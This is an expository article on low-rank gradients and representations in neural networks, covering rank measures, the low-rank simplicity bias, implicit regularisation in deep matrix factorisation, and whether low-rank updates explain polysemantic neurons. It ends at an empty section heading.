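# Low-rank gradients in neural networks and neurons that encode several features

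## Weights, gradients, rank and features

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, called neurons, whose connections have numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights in many small steps, each of which changes a whole matrix of weights. A matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns could change in a thousand independent directions at each step. In many networks, the changes concentrate in far fewer directions, and the matrix of changes is then called low-rank.

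Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, argue that gradient updates with few independent directions force single neurons to encode several unrelated properties of the input at once. They propose this to explain why models trained on several kinds of input, such as images and patient records, often end up ignoring some of them. If the basic idea holds, it should apply well beyond such models.

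Whether a neuron encodes several features matters most to people who try to understand a network one neuron at a time. That method works when each neuron stands for one thing. If a neuron responds to both dog faces and legal jargon, its activity alone does not show which of them was in the input. If the weight updates cause this overlap, a different training method might produce more readable neurons. If the cause is that the network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, changing the updates would probably help much less.

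### Layers, neurons and training steps

A basic neural network layer takes a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. This gives $m$ numbers, $z = Wx$, called the pre-activations. The layer then applies a non-linear function to each of them, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting numbers are the activations.

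Row $i$ of $W$ holds the weights $w_i$ of neuron $i$, which computes the weighted sum $z_i = w_i \cdot x$. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) uses this layout. Others transpose the matrix, so a neuron can also be a column, as *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) notes for language models. The choice doesn't affect anything below.

Training needs a loss $L$, a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is a matrix $G$ of the same shape as $W$, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as the weight $W_{ij}$ rises. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

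$$W \leftarrow W - \eta G,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Computing $G$ over an entire dataset at every step would cost too much, so in practice each step uses a mini-batch, a random sample of the training examples, and averages their gradients. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

### The gradient as a sum of outer products

The gradient of a layer has a special form, which follows from the chain rule. Consider one training example. The loss depends on $W$ only through the pre-activations $z$, so write $\delta_i$ for the rate at which the loss changes with $z_i$. The vector $\delta$ is the layer's error signal, and backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the output. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only $z_i$, and it does so at the rate $x_j$, because $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$. Multiplying the two rates gives

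$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j, \qquad\text{or, for the whole matrix,}\qquad G = \delta x^\top.$$

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) contains the same derivation. The product of a column vector and a row vector is an outer product, whose rows are all multiples of the row vector. For example, with $x = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (3, -1)$, the gradient has the rows $(3, 6)$ and $(-1, -2)$. Both are multiples of $x$, so the matrix has only one independent row and its rank is one.

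A single example therefore moves all the neurons' weight vectors parallel to the input $x$. The updates differ only in size and sign, and a neuron whose error signal is zero gets no update.

For a mini-batch of $B$ examples the gradient is the average of $B$ such terms:

$$G = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \delta_b x_b^\top.$$

Suppose the second example has input $(1, 0)$ and error signal $(0, 1)$. Adding its outer product to the one above gives a matrix with rows $(3, 6)$ and $(0, -2)$, which has rank two. If the second input were $(2, 4)$ instead, the rank would not rise above one for any error signal, because $(2, 4)$ is a multiple of $(1, 2)$.

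So the rank of the gradient cannot exceed the number of terms, and it is lower when the inputs or the error signals are linearly dependent. Katz and colleagues prove the bound for language models, where each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt contributes one term, so a prompt of $n$ tokens gives a gradient of rank at most $n$. *Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks Backward Propagation and Hessian in Matrix Form* (2017) gives a bound of $rt$ for a mini-batch of $r$ examples in a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at each of $t$ time steps.

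*Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) gets a more useful limit on the gradient's rank by writing the sum as one matrix product. If the error signals are the columns of one matrix and the inputs are the columns of another, the gradient is the error matrix times the transposed input matrix, up to the factor $1/B$. A product never has a higher rank than either of its factors. This matters for large models because a batch may hold more tokens than the weight matrix has rows or columns, and counting the terms in the sum then puts no further limit on the rank. Any low rank must then come from the inputs or the error signals.

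### Three measures of rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows, which equals the number of its linearly independent columns. The singular value decomposition describes any matrix by a set of perpendicular input directions, each of which the matrix maps to an output direction and scales by some factor. These factors are the singular values, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq 0$, and the rank is the number that are nonzero.

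Rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, which is too crude for measurements on real networks. A singular value of 0.0001 adds as much to the rank as one of 1,000, and rounding errors alone can give a computed matrix full rank. When researchers call a gradient or a representation low-rank, they nearly always mean that a few singular values dominate. They measure this dominance in more than one way.

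Effective rank dates from 2007, when Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it for signal processing. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the results $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$ add up to one like probabilities. Then take the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities spread out, and exponentiate it:

$$\mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

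The effective rank lies between one and the rank. It equals one when only one singular value is non-zero, and the rank when all the non-zero singular values are the same. Roy and Vetterli illustrate this with a four-by-four matrix that depends on a correlation $\rho$. The rank is 4 at both $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 0.9$, but the effective rank given by their formula falls from 4 to about 1.5.

Stable rank compares the sum of the squared singular values with the largest of them:

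$$\mathrm{srank}(A) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Like the effective rank, the stable rank lies between one and the rank. It also varies continuously with the matrix, and *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) gives this as the reason to prefer it in numerical work. Small singular values count for much less in the stable rank than in the effective rank because the stable rank squares the singular values before adding them.

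A matrix with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has rank 3. The normalised values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their entropy is about 0.64, so the effective rank is $e^{0.64}$, or about 1.9. The stable rank is $(64 + 1 + 1)/64$, or about 1.03. The measures can differ by far more than this, as the last row of the table shows.

| Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
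| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.03 |
| 10, then one hundred values of 1 | 101 | 89 | 2 |

The matrix in the last row has one strong direction and a hundred weaker ones. It is very nearly low-rank when measured by stable rank, but close to full rank when measured by effective rank. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim about how many directions a network has should name the measure used.

The literature uses the term "effective rank" inconsistently. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes that the stable rank has also been called "effective rank". *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), whose results underlie much of the later argument, omits the exponential from Roy and Vetterli's definition. Its figures are therefore entropies, so a value of 2.0 in its plots corresponds to about 7.4 directions.

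### Four things that can have low rank

The phrase "low rank" also shifts in what it describes. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*, list weights, gradients and activations as separate cases, along with adapters, which are small trainable matrices that engineers add to a finished model's weights. For the claim about neurons, four objects need to stay apart:

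- the weight matrix $W$ itself;
- the gradient $G$ at one training step;
- the accumulated change $W_t - W_0$, meaning the weights after $t$ steps minus the weights at the start;
- the representation, meaning the matrix of a layer's activations over a dataset, with one column per input.

A layer with three neurons and three inputs shows that the gradient, the accumulated weight change, the weight matrix and the representation can differ in rank. Let $W$ start as the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ignore the non-linear function for now. Suppose we train on one example at a time with step size 1. The first input is $(1,0,0)$ with error signal $(-1,0,0)$, and the next two examples follow the same pattern in the second and third positions. After one step the diagonal of $W$ is 2, 1, 1. The gradient and the accumulated change both have rank one, while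 the weight matrix has rank three. After three steps the diagonal is 2, 2, 2, so the accumulated change also has rank three, although each gradient had rank one. On a dataset whose inputs are all multiples of $(1,0,0)$, the representation has rank one even though the weights have full rank.

The non-linear function can also give the representation a higher rank than the weight matrix. Let $W$ have rows $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so that its rank is one. The inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ produce the pre-activations $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which lie on a single line through the origin. ReLU turns these into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the representation has rank two.

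The same happens in a full-sized network. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018), the researchers set all but the first hundred singular values of a pre-activation matrix to zero, and the activations after the non-linear function still had full rank. But the extra directions were fairly weak. The first hundred directions still explained 94% of the variance, so a graded measure of rank would have risen much less than the exact rank did.

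In a deep linear network, which has no non-linear functions between its layers, the gradient of one layer contains the weight matrices of the other layers as factors, so low-rank weights lead to low-rank gradients and activations. Balzano and colleagues explain this but warn that the relationship is more complex in non-linear networks, and that the theory covers almost only the linear case.

In practical networks, the ranks of the weights, gradients and activations have to be measured separately. Balzano and colleagues reproduce a measurement of how the weights change over training in the second-to-last layer of four networks, ranging from a deep linear network to a vision transformer. In each network, training changes only a small fraction of the singular values and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The weights can still have full rank, because they start out random. *Lillama* (2024) reports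 that the activations of trained transformers are closer to low-rank than their weights are.

Results for single gradients are more mixed. Sonthalia and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer network and certain kinds of data, the gradient of the first layer is close to a matrix of rank one or two, even though it sums over every training example. For *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) trained NanoGPT, a small language model that researchers use for experiments. In its MLP blocks (pairs of weight matrices with a non-linear function between them), the activations had a very low stable rank compared with the maximum of 3,072, but the singular values of the gradients stayed well spread out.

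Part of that contrast comes from how rank is measured. Davis and Drusvyatskiy use the nuclear rank of the gradient, which is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. It is never smaller than the stable rank of the same matrix. For the singular values 8, 1 and 1, the nuclear rank is about 1.5 and the stable rank is 1.03. The choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, because at the layer that turns tokens into vectors, the nuclear rank of the gradient grew from roughly 100 to 400 during training, which is hard to describe as a handful of directions.

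Davis and Drusvyatskiy trace the low stable rank of the activations to functions like ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. This makes the average activation vector large, which produces one dominant singular value that carries little information about the individual inputs. When they replaced ReLU in a small random model with a gated function whose outputs average close to zero, the stable rank grew in proportion to the width of the layer.

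*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports effective rank measured on ten million activation vectors from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. The outputs of the MLP block had an effective rank of about 90% of the available dimensions. The outputs of attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, had an effective rank of about 60%. These results do not contradict the earlier study, which measured activations inside the MLP block of a different model. Together, the studies show that "the representation has low rank" is not very informative without specifying which activations were measured.

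The claim about neurons uses a result about representations to explain gradients. Huh and colleagues measured the representation, meaning the activations just before a network's last layer, and Chaudhuri and colleagues cite that result as the reason gradient updates have limited rank. Low rank in the representation does not by itself establish low rank in the gradients, so this step needs a separate argument.

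### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this image contains a wheel". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, so that the feature is present to the degree that the activations point in that direction.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Chaudhuri and colleagues focus mostly on neurons that mix features from different kinds of input, such as one from an image and one from a patient's record.

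In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent the features cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another to some degree. The toy models that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022 are the standard illustration.

Superposition and polysemantic neurons often occur together, but a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features, one along $(1, 1)$ and the other along $(1, -1)$. The directions are perpendicular and there are as many dimensions as features, yet both neurons change whenever either feature does.

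## Why deep networks prefer low-rank solutions

A network with far more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in infinitely many ways. These solutions differ in how many directions the activations spread over. Deep networks tend to reach solutions whose activations spread over few directions, a tendency called the low-rank simplicity bias.

Two other tendencies are also called "simplicity bias". Networks appear to favour functions that a short program could describe, and they often rely on whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn and neglect the rest. Low rank is distinct from both kinds of simplicity. The identity matrix takes a few words to describe but has full rank, while a rank-one matrix built from random numbers takes thousands of digits to write down. A low-rank representation can also depend on many features, since a single direction can carry the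 sum of ten. Huh and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the effective rank of the network's embeddings, meaning the activations just before the last layer, and make no claim about how simple the network's function is.

### How effective rank changes with depth

To compare networks of different sizes, Huh and colleagues measure effective rank on a Gram matrix. They run a set of test inputs through the network and record the cosine of the angle between the activation vectors for each pair of inputs. The matrix has rank one if all the vectors lie on one line, and it is the identity matrix, with full rank, if they are all perpendicular. Its singular values are the squares of those of the length-normalised activations. Squaring widens the gaps between these values, so the published effective ranks are lower than those of the activations themselves.

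The researchers first drew 4,096 random sets of weights for untrained networks 32 units wide, with depths from 1 to 16, and found that the effective rank fell as layers were added, with or without ReLU between them. They then trained networks on data from a linear map whose rank they had chosen, which they call the task rank. Training moved the effective rank towards the task rank, but the deeper networks still ended lower. The same trend appeared with six non-linear functions.

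In another experiment, Huh and colleagues fitted linear networks of depth 1, 2, 4 and 8 to the same data with six training methods. Two of the methods use no gradients. One was an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, and the other was random search, which kept the best of 100,000 randomly drawn sets of weights. The bias towards low rank in deeper networks persisted across the methods, although random search never fitted the data completely.

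If an evolutionary search also produces low-rank representations, low-rank gradients can't be necessary for them. This weakens the argument about neurons where it infers low-rank gradients from low-rank representations.

Deep networks also start with a lower effective rank, so the difference after training might come from initialization alone. To check this, the researchers gave networks of every depth starting weights with the same low-rank distribution as those of a 32-layer network. The shallower networks still ended with a higher effective rank than the deeper ones.

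However, the deepest networks in this experiment never reached zero training error on the task, which had rank 24 out of a possible 32, even after a long search over learning rates, momentum and schedules. Some of their low rank therefore comes from failing to fit the data, whereas the low-rank bias is supposed to be a preference among solutions that fit.

### Adding redundant linear layers

In a non-linear network, extra layers also enlarge the set of functions that the network can compute, which complicates any comparison between networks of different depths. Huh and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each weight matrix with a product of several matrices, with nothing non-linear between them. Multiplying these matrices together after training gives a single matrix again, so the expanded network can compute exactly the same functions as the original.

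They tried this on image classifiers. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, and the column headings give the number of matrices that replaced each original matrix. The small network has four convolutional layers and two ordinary ones.

| Network | Dataset | Original | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | CIFAR-10 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| Small network | CIFAR-100 | 57.0 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 61.5 |
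| AlexNet, 8 layers | ImageNet | 57.3 | 59.1 | | |
| ResNet10, 10 layers | ImageNet | 62.8 | 63.7 | | |
| ResNet18, 18 layers | ImageNet | 67.3 | 67.7 | | |

The gain shrinks as the original network gets deeper. For a 34-layer network, Huh and colleagues report worse accuracy in one part of their paper and no noticeable improvement in another. They also report gains of 6.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on CIFAR-10 for four matrices, but their tables list those gains for two matrices combined with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

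The expanded small network learned a lower-rank representation and overfitted less, but it is less clear whether the low rank caused the better accuracy. When the researchers kept the original network and penalised its effective rank directly, the gain in accuracy was 0.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. Penalising stable rank gave gains of 0.9 and 1.3 points, while replacing each matrix with two gave 2.2 and 4.2. If low rank explained the whole gain from the extra matrices, one would expect the penalties to produce more of it. Huh and colleagues suggest that the redundant layers combine an effect of the architecture with an effect of gradient descent, and that a penalty can't easily reproduce both. Redundant layers also change training in ways unrelated to rank, so these accuracy figures are fairly weak evidence that low rank itself helps.

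### What Huh and colleagues proved

The abstract of the first version, from March 2021, claimed a proof that low-rank solutions take up a growing share of the possible weight settings as linear networks get deeper, in the limit of infinite width. The second version and the published abstract of 2023 present this only as a conjecture. If most weight settings of a deep network give low-rank embeddings, almost any search method is likely to find a low-rank solution.

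The published theorem is narrower than the conjecture because it covers only linear networks whose weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution, in the limit of infinite width. Under those conditions, multiplying by one more random matrix never raises the effective rank of the product. A simplified case shows why one would expect this. Suppose every layer stretches one direction by 2 and leaves another unchanged. One layer has singular values 2 and 1, but the product of four layers has 16 and 1, so the first direction's share of their sum rises from 67% to 94%. The directions that random matrices stretch do not line up so neatly, but the stretching compounds in a similar way.

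Huh and colleagues start their proof from a known formula for the singular values of such a product and differentiate the effective rank with respect to depth. In the last step, they state that the resulting integral is negative but do not show the calculation. Simulations with matrices of size 32 and 256 match the formula for the singular values well, so the result is probably right. But it concerns random weights, and they point out that gradient descent may favour a region of weight space that random sampling would never find. For trained or non-linear networks, the conjecture rests on experiments.

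### How gradient descent favours large singular values

A separate line of work explains why training itself would favour few directions. It studies matrix completion, in which the task is to recover a whole matrix from some of its entries. Recommending films is a typical use, with people as rows, films as columns and known ratings as the observed entries. The method writes the unknown matrix as a product

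$$W = W_N W_{N-1} \cdots W_1$$

and runs gradient descent on all the factors. This amounts to training a linear network with $N$ layers. The factors are large enough for the product to have full rank, so nothing in the set-up forces a low-rank answer. When the weights start near zero and the steps are small, the answer nevertheless tends to have low rank.

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) explained the preference for low-rank solutions under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assume a balanced start, which means that $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^\top$ for neighbouring factors, so these factors have the same singular values and matching directions. The start is approximately balanced if all the weights are close to zero.

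Consider one singular value $s$ of the product. Under balance, each factor contributes the same amount $a = s^{1/N}$, so that $s = a^N$. Let $g$ be the rate at which the loss falls as $s$ rises. A small change in one factor's contribution reaches $s$ multiplied by the other $N-1$ factors, so it changes $s$ by $a^{N-1}$ times as much. Gradient flow therefore moves each factor's contribution at the speed $g\,a^{N-1}$. All $N$ factors move at once, and each movement reaches $s$ multiplied by $a^{N-1}$ again:

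$$\frac{ds}{dt} = N \cdot a^{N-1} \cdot g\,a^{N-1} = N g\, s^{\,2-2/N}.$$

Arora and colleagues prove the general version, in which the singular vectors can rotate during training. With a single matrix, the exponent is zero, so the size of $s$ doesn't affect how fast it grows. With two or more factors, large singular values grow faster than small ones.

The third column of the table below gives the speed of a singular value of 1 divided by the speed of one of 0.01, when both have the same gradient. For the last column, two singular values start at 0.01, and the gradient for the first is always twice as strong as for the second. The column gives the size of the second when the first reaches 1.

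| Factors $N$ | Exponent $2-2/N$ | Ratio of speeds | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 464 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 1,000 | 0.033 |

With one matrix, the second direction ends up about half as strong as the first, and the effective rank of the pair is 1.9. With three factors, the effective rank is only 1.2. If the first direction is enough to fit the data, the gradient then fades and the second direction stays weak.

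Experimental results are consistent with this account. Arora and colleagues took random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, revealed some of the entries, and trained products of two, three and four factors. Products of three and four factors recovered the matrix much better than products of two when few entries were revealed, and all the products did well when many were. On a sample of real film ratings, the singular values again grew slowly while small and quickly once large, and this difference was sharper with three factors than with two.

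Training also proceeds in stages as singular values grow one after another. When all the weights are zero, the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. Such a point is called a saddle. Training that starts nearby moves slowly at first, then escapes in one direction and may slow down again near another saddle. *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Cao, Qian and colleagues, 2022) proves that recovering a matrix of rank $R$ takes $R$ such escapes. If training stops once the data fit, it has learned only as many directions as it needed to fit them.

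Recent work has begun to drop the idealisation of infinitely small steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) study ordinary and stochastic gradient descent in the simplest deep linear networks, whose weight matrices are diagonal. In these networks the bias favours few non-zero entries, the counterpart of few non-zero singular values. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* contains their proof that the bias survives steps of realistic size, with a disturbance that vanishes as the steps shrink. The result does not yet carry over to full matrices, whose singular vectors can rotate during training.

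### Does training minimise a norm or the rank?

In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, in the two-factor case, gradient descent converges to the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among all those that fit the data. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and engineers often minimise it instead of rank because it is much easier to work with. Gunasekar and colleagues proved this only for the special case in which the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order in which they are multiplied makes no difference.

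Arora and colleagues extended the proof to any number of factors. The conjecture predicts that depth makes no difference, but in their experiments it clearly did. They also compared the trained products with the solutions that have the lowest nuclear norm. The two coincided when many entries were observed, but when few were, the trained products had a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank. According to *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022), Li and colleagues formally refuted the conjecture in 2020, and Razin and Cohen proposed in the same year that training minimises rank instead.

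Razin and Cohen's case against norms rests on a problem small enough to check by hand. A two-by-two matrix has three known entries and one unknown, $x$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has determinant $-1$ for every value of $x$. With two or more factors, a singular value slows to a halt as it approaches zero, so the determinant of the product can never change sign during training. If it starts out positive, training can approach a perfect fit only if the bottom right entry shrinks towards zero while $|x|$ grows without limit, since otherwise the determinant would turn negative. Every norm of the matrix then goes to infinity, so training can't be minimising any of them. The effective rank meanwhile falls towards one, because one singular value grows like $|x|$ and the other shrinks like $1/|x|$.

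Minimizing rank does not perfectly describe the outcome of training either. Arora and colleagues construct measurements for which gradient flow, if it fits the data, ends at the matrix with 1, 1, 0 on the diagonal. Putting any number $\varepsilon$ in the two off-diagonal positions next to the ones would fit the data equally well. The singular values would then be $1+\varepsilon$, $1-\varepsilon$ and 0. Their sum stays at 2, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ the rank drops to one. So training reaches a rank-two solution although a rank-one solution exists. The example starts from an exact multiple of the identity matrix and may well depend on that symmetry. Still, it supports their suspicion that no single quantity describes which solutions training favors. The growth law is a safer guide. It predicts a few large singular values and many small ones, but not that the number of large ones is as small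 as possible.

### ReLU networks

The growth law applies to linear networks, but the theory for ReLU networks is much less settled. Timor and colleagues study the smallest interesting case, two layers with two neurons each, trained on two examples. They prove that a solution with a rank-one first layer nearly always exists. In this solution, the first layer's two neurons have weight vectors that point in opposite directions, and each responds to only one of the inputs.

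They then prove that gradient flow doesn't find the rank-one solution. The two inputs must be more than 90 degrees apart but not opposite, the two target outputs must be linearly independent, and the weights must start small. Under these conditions, whenever training fits the data, the first layer ends with rank two. Because the gradient is a sum of outer products, once a neuron responds only to the first input, its updates are all parallel to that input, and the other neuron's updates are parallel to the second. The weight vectors therefore end up too close to the directions of the two inputs to be exactly opposite.

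Timor and colleagues also show that the weights often end up far from rank one by any graded measure of rank. For inputs 120 degrees apart, they prove that the probability of this is at least 22%. An experiment with inputs just over 90 degrees apart suggests that it is much more common than the bound guarantees. Of 288 training runs, 79 reached negligible loss, and none of those had a stable rank near one.

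The counterexample shows that ReLU networks don't always minimise the rank of their weights. It doesn't contradict the finding by Huh and colleagues that representations have low rank, because every solution that fits this problem has a rank-two representation, including the one with rank-one weights. The target outputs are linearly independent, so the two activation vectors must be too.

Timor and colleagues also prove that very deep ReLU networks have low stable rank, on average across layers, when they fit the data with the smallest possible weights. Suppose a network with $k$ layers fits the data, and each of its weight matrices has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of at most $B$. If a deeper network with $k'$ layers fits the same data with the smallest total norm, the harmonic mean of the square root of the stable rank across its layers is at most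 $B^{k/k'}$. With $k = 3$ and $B = 4$, the bound for a six-layer network is 2, which corresponds to a stable rank of 4. For thirty layers, the bound is about 1.15, or a stable rank of about 1.3.

In the proof, the low rank arises because the network outputs a single number. A deep network can compute that number in its first $k$ layers and then pass it along through layers that are one neuron wide. With many outputs, those later layers would need more than one neuron each. The bound is an average across layers, so a few layers may keep a high rank. No one has shown that gradient flow on the squared loss finds the weights of smallest norm. In practice, engineers often push towards them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but weight decay itself causes low rank, as *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks* also finds. For classification, Timor and colleagues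 prove a similar bound without weight decay, but only if training reaches the best possible solution of a related problem, which is not guaranteed.

Low rank may also be a by-product of condensation, which *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes as neurons gathering into groups that each behave as a single neuron. The rank of a weight matrix cannot exceed the number of groups, but the paper calls this low-rank bias "arguably secondary". If that is right, the sharing of neurons between features may depend mainly on how few distinct neurons the layer has. A layer of a thousand neurons in ten groups has only ten different responses to divide its features among, and its low rank would be a result of this grouping.

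### When fewer directions help and when they hurt

A preference for low-rank solutions helps when the task itself is low-rank. Huh and colleagues trained linear networks on tasks of rank 4, 16 and 30. Deeper networks generalised better on the low-rank task, and shallower ones on the high-rank task. Depth also helps when the training labels are noisy. When the noise stayed fixed throughout training, shallow networks fitted it perfectly, while deeper ones could not and did better on clean test data. The best depth varied with the amount of noise.

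Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can weaken the bias. Most large networks now have them. In linear networks with these connections, the effective rank stopped falling after about eight layers. Huh and colleagues suggest two reasons: the added input preserves directions that the layer would otherwise shrink, and the connections create short paths that make the network effectively shallower. The bias is therefore probably weaker in a modern transformer than in a plain deep network.

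Training can also settle on a solution that uses more directions than it needs, even when a lower-rank solution would have a lower loss. Near the end of training, a classifier's activations often bunch tightly around one point per class, with the points spread as evenly as possible. This pattern is known as neural collapse, and for ten classes it takes nine directions. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024) studies a simplified model in which neural collapse across several layers is not optimal, because solutions of lower rank achieve a lower loss. Training still often arrives at neural collapse, and Sukenik and colleagues had found that it does so more consistently with wider layers, weaker regularisation or smaller learning rates.

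The low-rank bias is harmful when it removes a feature that the network will need later. The growth law suggests how this could happen. Suppose two features both predict the training labels, and the gradient for one is twice as strong. In the three-factor example above, the stronger feature reaches 1 while the weaker one is still at 0.045. The stronger feature is enough to predict the training labels, so training performance doesn't reveal the problem. If that feature is missing or misleading in new data, the network has learned too little of the weaker one to rely on it instead.

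Modality collapse, in which a model ignores one kind of input, is not in itself evidence of polysemantic neurons. A model trained on images and patient records could learn to read the images first, fit the labels with them and never learn to use the records, even if no neuron encoded features from both.

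## Why a single gradient update has low rank

Some arguments put exact limits on the gradient's rank by counting dimensions. Others show only that a few singular values dominate, and they need assumptions about the data and the activation function. Both are more direct evidence than low-rank solutions, which don't show that the updates behind them had low rank.

### Exact limits

The rank of a layer's gradient is at most the rank of its inputs, the rank of its error signals or the number of examples (or tokens) in the batch, whichever is smallest. A larger batch removes only the limit set by the number of examples.

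A deep linear network that sorts images into ten classes might have a hidden layer with a 512-by-512 weight matrix. The last layer produces ten scores, and the softmax function turns them into ten probabilities $p$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error at the output is $p - y$, where $y$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The entries of $p$ and of $y$ both add up to one, so the entries of $p - y$ add up to zero. Every output error therefore lies in the same nine-dimensional space.

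Backpropagation carries this error to hidden layer $l$ by multiplying it by the transposed weight matrices of the later layers:

$$\delta_l = W_{l+1}^\top \cdots W_L^\top (p - y).$$

In a linear network, these matrices act the same way on every example, and a fixed linear map can't turn nine dimensions into more than nine. So the gradient of the hidden layer has rank at most 9 out of 512, even for a batch of a million images.

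*Low-Rank Learning by Design* gives a general rule for linear networks, which is that the rank of a layer's gradient cannot exceed the rank of the data, of the output errors or of any other layer's weight matrix. The paper's formula also includes the layer's own weight matrix, but that can't be right, because a layer whose weights are all zero can still receive a non-zero gradient. For ten classes the paper gives a limit of 10, and the softmax lowers it to 9.

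A narrow layer also limits the rank of gradients throughout the network. The researchers trained a linear network with 128 neurons per layer to reconstruct 128-dimensional random data, then cut the middle layer to 16 neurons. No gradient in the network then had a rank above 16. The layers before the narrow one receive error signals that have passed back through it, and the layers after it receive activations that have passed forward through it. Gradients in a full-width network had the same limit when the data came from a 16-dimensional subspace.

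These limits are higher when a network uses the same weights many times. In a recurrent network, the gradient is the sum of contributions from all time steps. If a recurrent layer of two neurons sits between layers of 128, each step adds at most rank two to the gradients of the neighbouring layers, so fifty steps can produce rank 100. Convolutional layers reuse their weights at every position in an image, and transformers reuse theirs at every token. In line with this, the gradients of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG11, had higher rank when the images were larger. In BERT, an early transformer language model, the gradient rank near the input fell to one when the text was only one token long.

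For most hidden layers of a large language model, then, counting dimensions gives little information about the gradient's rank, because a batch contains many thousands of tokens and the output classes are the words and word pieces of a vocabulary that is usually larger than the width of the layers.

### How activation functions lift the limits

With a non-linear activation function $\phi$, backpropagation has an extra step at each layer:

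$$\delta_l = \big(W_{l+1}^\top \delta_{l+1}\big) \odot \phi'(z_l).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\phi'(z_l)$ is the vector of activation function slopes at each neuron. For ReLU, the slope is one if the neuron is active and zero if it isn't. The slopes differ between examples, so the network no longer applies the same linear map to every error.

Suppose two neurons feed one output with weights 1 and 1, and the output error is 1 on each of two examples. In a linear network, both error signals are $(1, 1)$, so the gradient has rank one. With ReLU, suppose the first example activates only the first neuron and the second example only the second. The error signals are then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and if the inputs are linearly independent, the gradient has rank two even though there is only one output.

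A limit remains, but it is much looser. The matrix of error signals is the entry-by-entry product of two matrices, the slopes for all the examples and the errors from the layer above. Its rank is at most the product of their ranks. In a linear network every slope is one, so the slope matrix has rank one and changes nothing. If the errors span nine dimensions, a slope matrix of rank 57 raises the limit to 513, which has no effect in a layer with 512 neurons because the rank cannot exceed 512 anyway.

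*Low-Rank Learning by Design* also reports a test with a two-neuron bottleneck between layers of 128 neurons. ReLU raised the gradient rank above two, but not to full rank. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, raised it further. As that slope approached one, the function became linear and the rank fell back to two.

This test counted every singular value above the computer's rounding error, which for 32-bit numbers is about a ten-millionth of the largest singular value. Some of the restored directions may have been too weak to affect training. How much they matter depends on how much the slopes vary. If each neuron has nearly the same slope on every example, the slope matrix is close to rank one, and the gradient stays close to that of a linear network.

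### Gradients near rank one or two

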